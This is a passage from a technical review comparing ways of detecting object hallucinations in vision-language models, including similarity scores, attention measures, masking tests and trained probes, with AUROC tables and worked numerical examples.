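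In one ski scene, the image patches gave some support to a bag that wasn't there, while the instruction tokens gave it very little. The first part of the Instruction Lens Score uses this to correct the local score. For instruction tokens with hidden states $z_1,\dots,z_M$, it finds

$$s_{\text{cal}}(o)=\max_{1\le j\le M}\ \text{softmax}\big(z_j\cdot W_U/\tau\big)[o]$$

and multiplies GLSim's local score by it. Lai and colleagues set $\tau$ to 10, which flattens the probabilities. For the icing patch in the earlier example, it would turn 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 into 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29.

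The second part picks the four instruction tokens where the object word is most probable. It averages their hidden states to get $\bar z$, and their probabilities to get $\bar p$, and then computes

$$s_{\text{context}}(o)=\Big(2-\frac{\lVert h_o-\bar z\rVert}{\lVert h_o\rVert}\Big)\,\bar p,$$

where $h_o$ is the hidden state of the object word. The full score gives a weight of 0.4 to the corrected local score and 0.6 to this one.

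On COCO, Lai and colleagues report an AUROC of 86.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 83.2 for GLSim. The lead is bigger on newer models, with scores of 81.0 to 73.3 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 82.4 to 68.0 on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, the score reached 83.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 70.1 for GLSim.

Most of this comes from the instruction read-out rather than from similarity with patches. Alone, $s_{\text{cal}}$ scores 80.4 on LLaVA and 77.1 on Qwen3-VL, compared with 74.2 and 65.4 for the local score. This makes the result harder to treat as evidence of grounding. The instruction tokens have no position in the picture, so a high probability for "cake" can't show where the cake is. The model also predicts the start of its caption at the last instruction token, so some of the logit lens output there may be a prediction of the caption.

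Which tokens work better for the read-out depends on how the model is built. On InstructBLIP, where the instruction already shapes the image tokens, reading from the image tokens gave an AUROC of about 80, compared with about 72 from the instruction tokens. On LLaVA, a longer request for the same description raised the AUROC to 89.3, but it also changed the captions, which contained more hallucinations.

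CLEVR, which asks about properties such as colour, material and position in computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, is a harder test. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the Instruction Lens Score had an AUROC of 62.3 and GLSim had 50.3, which is no better than guessing. Both did better on Qwen3-VL-8B, at 77.7 and 62.7. GLSim's good results for attributes in captions evidently don't carry over to every type of attribute question.

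### Compact attention and matching patches

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, start from the idea that a real object should be tied to a particular region of the image. One of their two measures of this, Cross-modal Grounding Consistency (CGC), is similar to Contextual Lens, but at every layer it averages the cosine similarities of the best-matching 5% of patches instead of taking the single best one.

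The other measure, the Attention Dispersion Score (ADS), describes the shape of the attention from the word to the image. At each layer, Nguyen and colleagues average the attention over all heads and keep the 10% of patches with the most. They join neighbouring patches into blobs, including diagonal neighbours, and throw away the very small blobs. Let $m$ be the total attention on the blobs that remain. For the patches outside the top 10%, they compute the entropy of the attention and scale it so that $\hat H$ is 0 if one patch has everything and close to 1 if the attention is evenly spread. Then

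$$\text{ADS}=(1-m)\,\hat H.$$

If the blobs receive half of the attention and $\hat H$ is 0.6, ADS is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If they receive only a tenth and $\hat H$ is 0.95, ADS is 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86, which suggests a hallucination. As the formula stands, $m$ is also small when a word's total attention to the image is low, so ADS does not purely measure how scattered the attention is.

A classifier then learns from both measures at all layers. On COCO captions, it had an AUROC of 88 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 94 for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B. These figures are not directly comparable with GLSim's, because the classifier was trained on labelled captions and the labels came from GPT-4o rather than CHAIR.

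The training and the number of layers explain a good part of the result. CGC from only layers 6 to 12 of LLaVA gave an AUROC of 76.5, about the same as Contextual Lens, while CGC from all layers gave 84.4. Attention and similarity overlap a lot. On Qwen2.5-VL, each reached 93 alone, and the two together reached 95.

### Does closeness mean shared content?

All of these similarity scores rely on the assumption that a patch and a word with close hidden states represent the same thing. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It compared how a vision model and a text model arrange the same COCO scenes. Two photos of small birds had almost identical captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the similarity between the photos was −0.06. For two city photos, the similarity was 0.96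 between the images but only 0.44 between the captions.

Such extreme cases are uncommon. In about 2% of pairs, the similarity of the images differed from that of the captions by more than 0.4. The typical difference was about 0.17, compared with 0.05 between two text models and 0.07 between two vision models. The difference between CLIP's image and text sides was only slightly smaller, at roughly 0.15, even though CLIP was trained to match the two.

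Gideoni and colleagues argue that no linear map can fix this. A linear map can take every concept in one space to its counterpart in the other only if every linear relation among the concepts also holds among their counterparts. Suppose four concepts sit at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and their counterparts sit at (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). In both spaces, the step from the first concept to the second equals the step from the third to the fourth. But the fourth concept is four times the first only on the line, since four times (1, 1) is (4, 4). So no linear map takes all four concepts to their counterparts.

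Real images and words seem to differ in this way. In a test with analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", every text model had the right answer among its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time.

Two differences weaken this objection to the detectors. Gideoni and colleagues compared separate encoders, while a VLM has dozens of nonlinear layers that can bring its visual tokens closer to its words. Their theorem is also about exact relations, but a rough match can be enough for a detector, which only needs to score real objects higher than invented ones most of the time.

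*Attention Guided Alignment in Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Mahajan, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared the last layer's hidden states for images with those for matching text and for text from other images, in two VLMs designed to run efficiently. In ConvLLaVA, the similarities centred on about 0.5 for matching pairs and 0.2–0.3 for mismatched ones, with a lot of overlap. In MobileVLM-V2, both kinds of pair scored around 0.96 to 0.98. Since even an image and an unrelated caption score this high in MobileVLM-V2, a similarity of 0.97 between an image patch and a word in that model is not evidence that the word is grounded.

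This could happen if all the hidden states share a large common component. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. Add (20, 20) to both and they become (23, 24) and (24, 17), with a cosine of 0.98. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the same addition raises the cosine from 0.96 to 0.999. The better match still has the higher cosine, but the difference between the two pairs has shrunk from 0.96 to less than 0.02, so a little noise could reverse their order.

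Mahajan and colleagues see the overlap as a sign that these models rely on language and therefore hallucinate. They did not establish this, because they compared whole images with whole texts and did not check whether the individual captions with low similarity contained more hallucinations. Still, their results show that the same cosine similarity can mean different things in different models. Using a validation set, Lai and colleagues chose GLSim cut-offs of 0.093 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.014 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

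Even when closeness reflects shared content, it doesn't show that the patch led the model to write the word. The hidden state of "table" represents a table even if the model wrote the word only because parties usually have one. If the photo does contain a table, the table's patches may well resemble that hidden state, so the local score would be high for a mention that is true but not grounded. Distinguishing such mentions from grounded ones would require an intervention such as Neo and colleagues' replacement of an object's patches.

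The scores at least depend on the image, though they also depend partly on how late in the caption a word comes. When Chen, Yang and colleagues kept LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions but replaced the photos with a blank image, Contextual Lens and GLSim both fell to just above chance.

### Newer models

Three teams have now measured the two main similarity detectors on COCO captions, with these AUROCs:

| Detector and model | Park and Li | Chen, Yang and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
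|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Lens, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.4 | 79.3 | 70.8 |
| Contextual Lens, InstructBLIP-7B | 83.0 | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| Contextual Lens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.1 | – | – |
| Contextual Lens, Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Contextual Lens, Gemma-4-E4B | – | 53.9 | – |
| GLSim, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.2 |
| GLSim, InstructBLIP-7B | 85.0 | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| GLSim, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1 | – | – |
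| GLSim, Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| GLSim, Gemma-4-E4B | – | 80.2 | – |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the three results for GLSim are within a point of each other, which supports the original finding. Contextual Lens varies much more, and on Gemma-4-E4B it is barely better than guessing. GLSim still works on that model, so Gemma's hidden states contain useful information that Contextual Lens's single best match doesn't capture.

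GLSim scored poorly with Qwen3-VL-8B in one study and better in another. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' test it scored 64.7, below both Contextual Lens and the probability the model gave the word when writing it (66.5). Lai and colleagues got 73.3 for the same detector and model. The captions can't have been very similar, since about 21% of the objects were hallucinated in the first study and 11% in the second, and the detector's settings may have differed too.

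Qwen3-VL feeds features from its vision encoder into several layers of the language model, instead of only at the start. Lai and colleagues suspect this is why their score varied so much from layer to layer on that model. The layers that work well for LLaVA are therefore a poor guide to which layers will work for Qwen.

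## Does attention to the image amount to agreement with it?

In a VLM's language model, only attention carries information from the visual tokens to the position where the next word is written. If very little attention goes to the image at that point, the word probably came from something other than the image. Two simple detectors build on this idea, one by adding up the attention to the image and the other by adding up the attention to the caption written so far.

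### Counting attention to the image

The Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR) comes from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Let $A^{(l,h)}(y,v_i)$ be the attention weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to visual token $v_i$ when the model is about to write the word $y$. Then

$$\text{SVAR}_{5-18}(y)=\sum_{l=5}^{18}\ \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}A^{(l,h)}(y,v_i),$$

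where $H$ is the number of heads. Each layer adds the share of its attention that goes to the image, so the maximum over these 14 layers is 14. A low score makes the word suspect.

The choice of layers is based on what Jiang, Chen and colleagues observed in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In layers 5 to 18, the model already draws on the image for object words, although the logit lens can't decode the image patches into sensible words until layers 19 to 26. They concluded that the earlier layers move visual information to the word's position and the later layers interpret it. If so, too little attention to the image in the earlier layers would leave the model short of visual information.

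On 2,000 COCO photos, the average SVAR was 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, or about 12% and 9% of the attention per layer. Judging by the team's t-test, the gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap a lot. The AUROC was 74. Shikra is a harder case because about half of its attention goes to the image either way (53% for real objects and 49% for hallucinated ones).

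The sum also discards useful detail. A small network trained on each head's share separately raised the AUROC on LLaVA to 90.2. Layers 0 to 4 reached 89.6, nearly as high as layers 5 to 18, so the useful signal is less specific to the middle layers than the formula suggests.

To test whether attention affects what the model writes, Jiang, Chen and colleagues boosted the attention to the image in one group of layers at a time. These are the results for captions of 500 photos, where F1 measures how completely and accurately the captions cover the objects:

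| Layers boosted | Captions with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of objects | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 10.4% | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 53.4% | 14.3% | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4% | 15.7% | 77.2 |

Increasing attention to the image reduces hallucination in the earlier layers but makes almost no difference in the later ones. The boost has to be the right strength, though. A slightly stronger one in layers 5 to 18 cut the share of captions with a hallucination to 1%, but F1 dropped sharply to 49.3.

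### Counting attention to the caption

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measured the attention to the text the model has already written, which they call the "prelim". If $m$ is the number of input tokens and the object word is at position $k$, the Prelim Attention Score is

$$\text{PAS}(y_k)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1}A^{(l,h)}(k,j).$$

By default it uses only the model's first layer, and a high score makes the word suspect.

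The argument for it starts from mutual information, which measures how much the image $v$ reduces the model's uncertainty about the next word $Y_k$, given the instruction $t$ and the caption so far:

$$I(v;Y_k\mid y_{<k},t)=H(Y_k\mid y_{<k},t)-H(Y_k\mid y_{<k},t,v).$$

Here $H$ stands for entropy. Suppose the caption so far leaves four words equally likely to come next, which is an entropy of 2 bits. If the photo narrows them to one, the entropy drops to 0 and the photo has contributed 2 bits. If all four are still equally likely with the photo, it has contributed nothing, and Hoang-Xuan and colleagues would expect the word to be a hallucination.

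Calculating the first entropy requires the model's prediction without this particular photo. The team estimated that prediction by running the same caption with other photos, one for each object class, which took 80 extra runs on COCO. Across three models and two datasets, the entropy difference had an average AUROC of 74.5. A variant that uses the change in the word's own score before softmax reached 82.2. PAS needs no extra runs and reached 85.0.

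It is a little odd that the shortcut beats the quantity it was meant to approximate. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues blame noise in the estimate. Another possibility is that PAS measures something other than reliance on the image, and their own comparison of first-layer scores on COCO gives some support to this:

| Attention to | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption so far | 84.2 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
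| Instruction | 83.9 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Image | 84.1 | 85.3 | 77.0 |
| Start token | 83.1 | 85.4 | 82.1 |

Nothing comes before the start token, so it contains no information about the photo or the caption. Yet the attention it receives predicts hallucination almost as well as PAS does. The four attention shares add up to 1, so when one rises the total of the others must fall, and each can act as a proxy for the others. PAS's high score is therefore poor evidence that reliance on the earlier caption text is what matters.

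The first layer is also an odd place to look for signs that a model has stopped using the image, because no attention has taken place before it and the text positions don't yet contain any visual information. A more mundane explanation is that the caption takes a larger share of attention as it gets longer. Consistent with this, Chen, Yang and colleagues find that both scores vary mostly with a word's position.

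As detectors, both scores hold up well in other hands. These are the AUROCs for COCO captions:

| Score and model | Hoang-Xuan and colleagues | Chen, Yang and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.5 | 81.1 | 80.9 |
| SVAR, MiniGPT-4 | 88.0 | – | – |
| SVAR, Shikra | 71.9 | – | – |
| SVAR, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | – | 74.2 |
| SVAR, Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 79.3 | – |
| SVAR, Gemma-4-E4B | – | 76.2 | – |
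| PAS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.2 | 84.0 | – |
| PAS, MiniGPT-4 | 85.6 | – | – |
| PAS, Shikra | 84.5 | – | – |
| PAS, Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 77.1 | – |
| PAS, Gemma-4-E4B | – | 74.9 | – |

Averaged over the six VLMs that Chen, Yang and colleagues tested, SVAR scored 81.3 and PAS 81.2, ahead of GLSim at 79.5 and Internal Confidence at 76.2. Some published leads over GLSim are much larger, but they are probably unreliable. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues measured 64.1 for GLSim and Wen and colleagues measured 52.9, while three other teams got between 83 and 84. The two low scores probably come from a problem with the settings.

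### The same amount of attention, for different reasons

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination comes from too little attention to the image. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO photos and found that object words attend most to the image in layers 20 to 27. In those layers, words for real and hallucinated objects attended to the image about equally. They report the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL-7B in their supplement.

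Differences in the layers studied explain most of this apparent contradiction with SVAR. SVAR stops at layer 18, and boosting attention in layers 19 to 26 barely changed the captions, as one would expect if the amount of attention there doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues also describe the curves for real and hallucinated objects as highly similar over all layers, but they plot them on a scale from 0 to 1, where the difference between 12% and 9% would be hard to see.

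The later layers are also informative. A network trained by Jiang, Chen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 87.3 using only the attention shares of individual heads in layers 19 to 26. The average over heads may be the same for real and hallucinated objects even though individual heads behave differently.

The content of the attended patches might separate real objects from hallucinated ones even if the amount of attention doesn't. Wang and colleagues take the three visual tokens that receive the most attention from the object word in layers 20 to 27 and use the logit lens to find the most probable vocabulary word for each. They count the object as real if at least one of these three words has a semantic similarity above 0.8 to the object word, and as a hallucination otherwise. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, the logit lens decoded the attended patches as "suit" and "lug", the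 beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When the model invented a cell phone, the attention went to a blurry patch on the ground that the logit lens did not decode as a phone.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this check had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.65 and 0.72 for SVAR and 0.67 and 0.69 for Internal Confidence on the same captions. The check worked best with three patches. With only one, recall rose to 0.85 but precision fell to 0.59, because a real object fails whenever its single most attended patch is read as something else. With five, recall fell to 0.67, because a hallucinated object is more likely to match at least one of the patches.

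The check has the same weaknesses as the logit lens. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.79 on LLaVA to 0.70 on Qwen2-VL-7B, where Wang and colleagues could read meaningful words only in the last one or two layers. The check also relies on attention to select the right patches, and Park and Li found attention to be the worst of three ways to choose patches for GLSim. However, they used 32 patches, and the top three may be more reliable.

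### What happens when the attended patches are hidden

Wang and colleagues then covered the most attended patches in the photo and had the model write the whole description again. Some hallucinated objects disappeared. In one photo, the model had reported a handbag while attending to folds in clothing, and it stopped doing so when the folds were covered. They call these cases "visual uncertainty". Other objects came back, with the attention now on different patches. They call these cases "contextual prior", because the model seems to predict the object from the kind of scene. In one example, the model reported a microwave in a kitchen that had none. The attended patch correctly read as "vent", but the model wrote "microwave" anyway.

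On LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual uncertainty was about twice as common as contextual prior. This ratio is probably too high, because a caption written from scratch can change for many reasons, and an object may disappear from it without having depended on the covered patches. In one example where an invented bicycle disappeared, the new caption no longer mentioned a parked car either. A comparison with randomly covered patches would show how often objects disappear by chance, but the paper doesn't report one for this experiment.

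Wen and colleagues avoid this problem in a detector they call CADMP by keeping the caption fixed. First, they measure how the attention moves around the image from layer to layer. They average the attention over the heads and rescale it so that the weights on the visual tokens add up to 1, which gives a distribution $p_l$ for each layer. The drift between neighbouring layers is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

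$$K_l=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_l(v_i)\,\log\frac{p_l(v_i)}{p_{l-1}(v_i)}.$$

For an image with three patches, the drift is 0.03 if the attention goes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and 0.82 if it goes from the same starting values to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Rescaling removes the total attention to the image, so drift measures something that SVAR doesn't measure. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinated objects had more drift than real ones, mainly in layers 8 to 16.

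The second step finds the largest drift and takes the attention map from the layer just before it. Wen and colleagues paint the 30% of the image with the most attention grey, then run the model on the masked image with the same instruction and the same caption up to the word. They record how far the word's probability falls:

$$\Delta P=P(y\mid v,t,y_{<k})-P(y\mid v_{\text{masked}},t,y_{<k}).$$

If hiding a region of the image lowers the probability of "cake" from 0.60 to 0.15 and that of "dining table" from 0.40 to 0.38, then "cake" depended heavily on that region and "dining table" hardly at all. A small trained network combines the drift at every layer with the word's two probabilities and their difference.

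On COCO captions, the AUROC was 87.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 82.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 87.1 for InternVL-2.5-4B, which is 5 to 8 points above SVAR. Most of that comes from drift:

| Features | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 85.7 | 80.3 | 86.3 |
| Probabilities before and after masking | 72.8 | 66.1 | 57.8 |
| Both | 87.4 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
| Output probability, without masking | 71.5 | 63.6 | 61.8 |

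Adding the masking test to drift improves detection by 1 to 2 points. By itself, the test is hardly better than the word's output probability, and on InternVL it is worse. Replacing the full drift sequence on LLaVA with its largest value lowered the AUROC from 88.0 to 72.7, so the network must be learning from the pattern across many layers rather than relying mainly on one sudden jump in attention.

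### Dependence is not truth

Masking is a weak detector, even though it is the only one of these methods that changes the image. This lets it test directly whether the model needed a patch to write the word, which the passive scores can't show.

But the test measures whether a word depends on the image, and false words can depend on it too. Wen and colleagues treat a large fall in probability as a sign that the word is grounded. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has misread part of the image when a flagged word disappears after masking. If Wang and colleagues are right that most hallucinations on LLaVA are of this kind, covering the folds in the clothing would lower the probability of "handbag" and make the hallucination look grounded.

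The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the cake at the party is real and the mask covers it. The caption still contains the words "A family gathers round a birthday", and the candles and party hats may still be visible, so the probability of "cake" could stay high. The word would then look like a guess, although the model may have used the cake when it was visible. Covering more of the image would remove the visual clues but make it harder to tell which region mattered.

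Masking also takes more compute. SVAR and PAS use attention weights from the run that generated the caption. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues needed 18 GB of memory for either score, compared with 16 GB for a check on the output probabilities and 30 GB for Internal Confidence. Wen and colleagues need another run of the model for each word, because each word has its own mask, so a caption with six objects takes six more runs. Each run is quicker than writing a caption because the text already exists, but the vision encoder has to process the photo again. Wang and colleagues' test is even slower because the model rewrites the whole description, although they only use it for words that their first check has flagged. For a gain of 1 or 2 points, many users would probably leave out the masking.

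### Attention sinks

A high attention weight on an image token does not necessarily mean that the model is using relevant information from it. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, attract attention without containing anything relevant. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token has useful information for a head, the weight still has to go somewhere, often to the start token. Even a large weight contributes almost nothing if the vector it multiplies, which the layer computes from the attended token, is close to zero.

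Sinks also occur among the visual tokens. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe "inert tokens", which draw disproportionate attention and which the logit lens decodes into the same few irrelevant words in layer after layer. In *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, Chen, Tan and Shen (2026) find that the regions with the most attention don't always match the word. They think one cause is that language patterns from the earlier answer build up and pull the text away from what the attention covers. They also report that structural tokens, such as the markers between image and text, can direct high attention to areas unrelated to the object.

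Sinks affect each detector differently. Suppose two words each give 12% of their attention to the image. For one, 8 of the 12 points fall on the cake, and for the other, 8 fall on a blank patch of wall acting as a sink. SVAR gives both words the same score. The consistency check would detect that the wall doesn't read as "cake", but if sinks took all three of its places, it would also flag the word when the cake is real. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. In CADMP, a sink that keeps its large share from layer to layer would make the drift look smaller, and the mask might cover the wall instead of the cake.

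### When the right region gets the wrong word

Even without attention sinks, a patch can receive attention and contradict the word. Each attention weight comes from the dot product of a "query" vector at the word's position and a "key" vector at the patch, and nothing in training requires this product to be high only when the word and patch mean the same thing. For example, the area under the cake is a useful place to attend to when determining whether a picture of a party includes a table. The attention would be much the same whether or not a table is there, and only the content of the patches would differ.

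Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a VLM that sees a blue banana and answers "yellow". Across ten VLMs, they found that models that answer wrongly encode the visual evidence as strongly as those that answer correctly, which is in line with Veikherman and colleagues' results. The failure seems to come afterwards, when the evidence competes with what the model has learned about bananas. Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Seeing but Not Believing*. Highlighting the regions that receive attention in the deep layers improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

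So attention can be a poor guide to whether the model followed the evidence, even when it shows well where the evidence is. If the model attends equally to the banana whether it answers "yellow" or "blue", SVAR can't distinguish the two answers. A detector has to compare the word with what the patches contain, as the consistency check does. In this case it has to check the color specifically, because a patch that reads as "banana" supports both answers equally well.

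## What can trained probes find that fixed formulas miss?

A fixed formula such as SVAR or GLSim uses only the numbers its designers expected to matter, while a probe learns what matters from labelled examples. The gain can be large, as it was when Jiang, Chen and colleagues replaced the SVAR formula with a small trained network, but it is often hard to work out what a probe has learned.

### How to build a probe

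The simplest probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each component of a hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for hallucinated examples and low for real ones. With $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$, the state (1.5, 1) gives $z=2$ and $p=0.88$, while (0, 1) gives $z=-1$ and $p=0.27$. Many teams instead use a small neural network, which can also learn from combinations of components.

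The hidden state a probe uses depends on the probe's purpose. *TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) takes the state just before an object word, so the probe can give a warning before the model writes the word. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses the state at the word itself. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) averages the states over all the tokens of an answer.

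The labels determine what the probe learns to detect. Duan and colleagues count an object as hallucinated if a reference description of the image does not mention it, so a real object that the description leaves out gets the wrong label. Other teams label answers by asking a language model to compare each one with a reference answer.

A probe also needs separate test data, because it can fit a small training set by memorising accidental patterns. Miyazato and colleagues had about 3,100 training examples from one benchmark, while each hidden state of Llama-3.2-11B has 4,096 components. Compressing the states to 128 components raised the AUROC of their best single-layer probe from 75.5 to 85.7.

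A probe's high score on test data shows that the model's internal states contain information correlated with the labels. The model may not use that information, and the information may be unrelated to the image. For example, if hallucinations are more common late in a caption, a probe can score well by detecting the word's position. Such shortcuts can account for most of a probe's success. In *HaloProbe* (2026), a conventionally trained detector was only 52.7% accurate on test groups balanced so that such shortcuts would not help.

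### Predicting errors before the first word

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations before the model writes anything. They had eight VLMs answer 10,000 questions about images, drawn from six benchmarks. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer and marked about one in ten as a hallucination. On a sample of 200 answers, its labels matched the human consensus 97% of the time.

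The team then trained small networks on three kinds of state. The average output of the vision encoder depends only on the image. The last visual token's hidden state has also passed through the language model, but it comes before the question. The hidden state of the last question token has access to both the image and the question. These are the AUROCs, with hidden states from the language model's final layer:

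| Model | Vision encoder | Last visual token | Last question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.4 | 59.6 | 93.5 |
| Molmo-7B | 68.3 | 68.7 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7 | 66.8 | 91.5 |
| Phi-4-VL | 61.7 | 77.4 | 90.3 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 61.1 | 62.7 | 90.3 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 72.4 | 68.9 | 90.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 77.0 | 73.8 | 89.6 |
| FastVLM-7B | 68.3 | 70.3 | 61.4 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the last question token scores much higher than the vision encoder, even though that encoder has the highest score of the eight. The paper's abstract nevertheless gives this model as an example of one where visual features work best. The real exception is FastVLM-7B, where the last question token gives the worst result.

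These probes may be detecting hard questions rather than hallucinations. None of them has a written answer to compare with the image, and the vision encoder's output doesn't even reflect the question. However, the model computes the first word of its answer from the last question token's final hidden state, and that word is usually the answer to yes-or-no questions, which make up about two thirds of the total.

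But the question alone also helps predict hallucination. The models hallucinated on 47% of questions about videos and the order of events, 21% of those about knowledge and identity, and only 7% of those about attributes. Based on the published rates, a detector that used only the question's domain would have an AUROC of about 64.

For Llama-3.2-Vision, most of a probe's improvement over guessing probably came from the wording of the question. The model brings in image information only at certain layers, and the first layer isn't one of them. Yet a probe on the last question token at the first layer already had an AUROC of 86.2, compared with 92.6 at the best layer.

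The probes do pick up more than the topic. Within each of the two largest domains, which contain 60% of the questions, the probe on the last question token still had an AUROC of 86, averaged over the models. To separate difficulty from hallucination, the team would have needed to train a probe on the questions alone, and preferably test on a new benchmark, but they did neither. They split the questions at random, so all six benchmarks appear in both the training and the test data. Some photos probably do too, since POPE has six questions about each one.

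The distinction hardly matters for some uses, such as a system that could pass any risky question to a stronger model, whatever the reason for the risk. On Molmo-7B, one threshold caught 80% of the hallucinations, and 54% of the flagged questions led to a hallucination. But a score for the whole question can't show which part of the answer is wrong.

### Many probes or one good one

EnsemHalDet, the detector that Miyazato and colleagues built, combines many probes. It trains one logistic regression for each attention head and one for each layer's hidden state, which makes 1,280 and 40 probes for Llama-3.2-11B. It then selects up to ten that work well together on validation data and trains another logistic regression on their outputs. These are the AUROCs on two benchmarks of difficult questions about images:

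| Benchmark and model | Best single head | Heads combined | Best single layer | Layers combined | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama-3.2-11B | 78.7 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 84.9 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.2 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 87.4 |
| CRAG-MM, Pixtral-12B | 74.4 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-11B | 81.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.9 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 76.2 | 74.8 |
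| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral-12B | 73.7 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 80.2 |

Combining heads helps in five of the six cases, by 3 to 7 points. Combining layers adds almost nothing on CRAG-MM and 1.5 to 2.5 points on MMMU-Pro, where the test set has only about 170 questions and results varied by several points between runs. This difference makes sense because one head produces only a small part of what a layer adds, while a hidden state already accumulates the output of all the heads up to that layer. A single well-chosen layer seems to give most of the benefit, and the full combination roughly doubles the time per answer, from 2.5 to 5.2 seconds.

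Miyazato and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, including answers that leave out essential details. By this definition, the three models hallucinated on 80–84% of the CRAG-MM questions. That benchmark is designed for systems that can look things up, so the models may have answered many questions wrong because they lacked a fact, even if they read the image correctly.

### Neurons that respond to absent things

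Kim and colleagues searched individual neurons for the source of the signal. A neuron here is one component of the vector inside a layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each position separately.

The team collected 600 pairs of photos that differ in one element, such as a dog lying on a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. For each photo, they asked LLaVA-1.5 a yes-or-no question that fits it and one that fits the other photo. They recorded every neuron's activation at the word that differs ("meadow" or "bed"), using only questions that the model answered correctly. Then they sorted each neuron's activations into bins and calculated

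$$S=1-\sum_k\sqrt{p_k\,q_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of activations in bin $k$ for words that fit the photo and $q_k$ the share for words that don't. If the shares in two bins are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), $S$ is 0.4. If the two distributions are identical, $S$ is 0.

The neurons with the highest scores were mostly in the middle layers. Kim and colleagues set 900 of them to zero, about 0.26% of all the neurons. Accuracy on questions where the right answer was "no" fell from 48.0% to 41.5%, whereas it was 48.5% when they zeroed random neurons. Doubling the selected neurons' activations instead raised accuracy to 50.5%. These neurons therefore have some effect on the model's answers, but they were also highly active when it wrongly answered "yes". In these cases, a probe can detect an absence that is encoded in the model's activations but not reflected in its answer.

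A small classifier trained on these neurons recognised absent words with an accuracy of 97–99% on six VLMs. This probably overstates how well it works in general, because the data again included only questions that the model had answered correctly. The team then let the classifier overrule the model, answering "no" if it flagged any word in the question and "yes" otherwise. These are the accuracies before and after on POPE's hardest questions, which ask about absent objects that often occur with the ones in the photo:

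| Model | Right answer "yes" | Right answer "no" | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.7 → 78.2 | 68.8 → 91.5 | 79.8 → 84.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.7 → 72.4 | 65.2 → 92.3 | 74.9 → 82.4 |
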